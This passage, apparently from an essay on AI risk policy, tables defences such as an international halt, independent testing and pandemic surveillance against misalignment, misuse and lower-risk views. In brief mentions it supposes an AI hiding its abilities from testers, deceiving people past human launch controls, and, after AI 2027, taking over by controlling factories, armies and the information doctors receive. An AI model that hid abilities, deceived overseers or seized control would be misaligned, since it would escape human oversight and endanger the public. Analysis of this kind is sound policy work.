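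The table compares some of these measures under different assumptions about where the danger comes from.

| Measure | If an AI is misaligned | If people misuse AI | If AI never becomes this dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Prevents the most dangerous systems while it lasts | Limits new models, but existing ones remain | Sacrifices large benefits |
| Independent testing and better security | Helps, unless the AI hides its abilities | Helps | Costs little and catches ordinary faults |
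| Human control of nuclear launches | Stops direct use, but not deception | Makes hasty automation less likely | Still reduces accidents |
| Pandemic surveillance | Helps against disease, but not other routes | Helps | Helps against natural outbreaks |
| Fewer nuclear weapons | Lowers the highest possible death toll | Lowers it | Lowers the toll of an ordinary war |

Pandemic surveillance comes closest to passing both Narayanan and Kapoor's test and the one their reader added. Reducing arsenals is more controversial, because some strategists think large arsenals prevent war, and a government that feared its rival's AI would be reluctant to disarm.

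Defences that are useful whichever view is right make it harder to kill people with these weapons, but an AI that already ran the factories and armies, as in *AI 2027*, might not need a weapon to stay in control. If it also ran disease surveillance, it could determine what information doctors received. People who expect that kind of takeover have good reason to want controls on the AI itself, even if governments build the best defences they can.
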